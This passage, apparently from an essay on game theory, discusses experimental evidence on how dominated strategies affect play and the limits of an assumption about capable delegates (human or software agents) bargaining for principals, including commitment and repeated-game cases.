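Experience does not reliably remove the effect of a dominated strategy on play. Colman, Pulford and Crombie (2024), in *Persistence or Decay of Strategic Asymmetric Dominance in Repeated Dyadic Games?*, had 30 pairs play 50 rounds of three games that each contained a strictly dominated strategy, while a control group played the same games without that strategy. Players chose the dominating strategies more often when the dominated ones were present. This effect declined significantly over the rounds in the symmetric game, but not in the two asymmetric ones.

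In the Demand Game, DM and RM both dominate DL and RL, so the dominated strategies do not single out either alternative in this way. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the general assumption than against its use in this game.

### Capable delegates, and the limits of the assumption

One can reply that the assumption was meant to describe delegates, not students in a laboratory. The principals choose human experts or software agents whom they trust to play better than they could themselves. These delegates should recognise a dominated strategy and expect the others to do so too. This is a good answer to the objection based on a player who treats A, B and C as equally likely.

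The delegates' skill is a weaker answer to the signpost effect. If other delegates use a dominated strategy to decide between two equilibria, a capable delegate who knows this should do the same. Skill alone therefore does not make dominated strategies irrelevant. The principals also need some reason to think that their delegates ignore these strategies when choosing between equilibria. The delegates with books do ignore them, which proves that such delegates are possible but not that every skilled delegate is like them.

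Oesterheld and Conitzer also limit the assumption to games in which the delegates choose simultaneously, have no conflicting interests of their own, and cannot make further binding commitments or appoint delegates themselves. In the Temptation Game, if Ann's delegate could visibly commit to R before Bob's delegate chose, she would do so and earn 4 instead of 1. She would then be playing a strictly dominated strategy, so deleting it beforehand would change the outcome.

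The delegates must also play the game only once, because a move that is dominated in a single round may be worth making when the game is repeated, as cooperation can be in the prisoner's dilemma. Two countries that expect to bargain over many deserts are therefore playing a different game, and the principals would have to apply the assumption to the delegates' complete plans for all the rounds.
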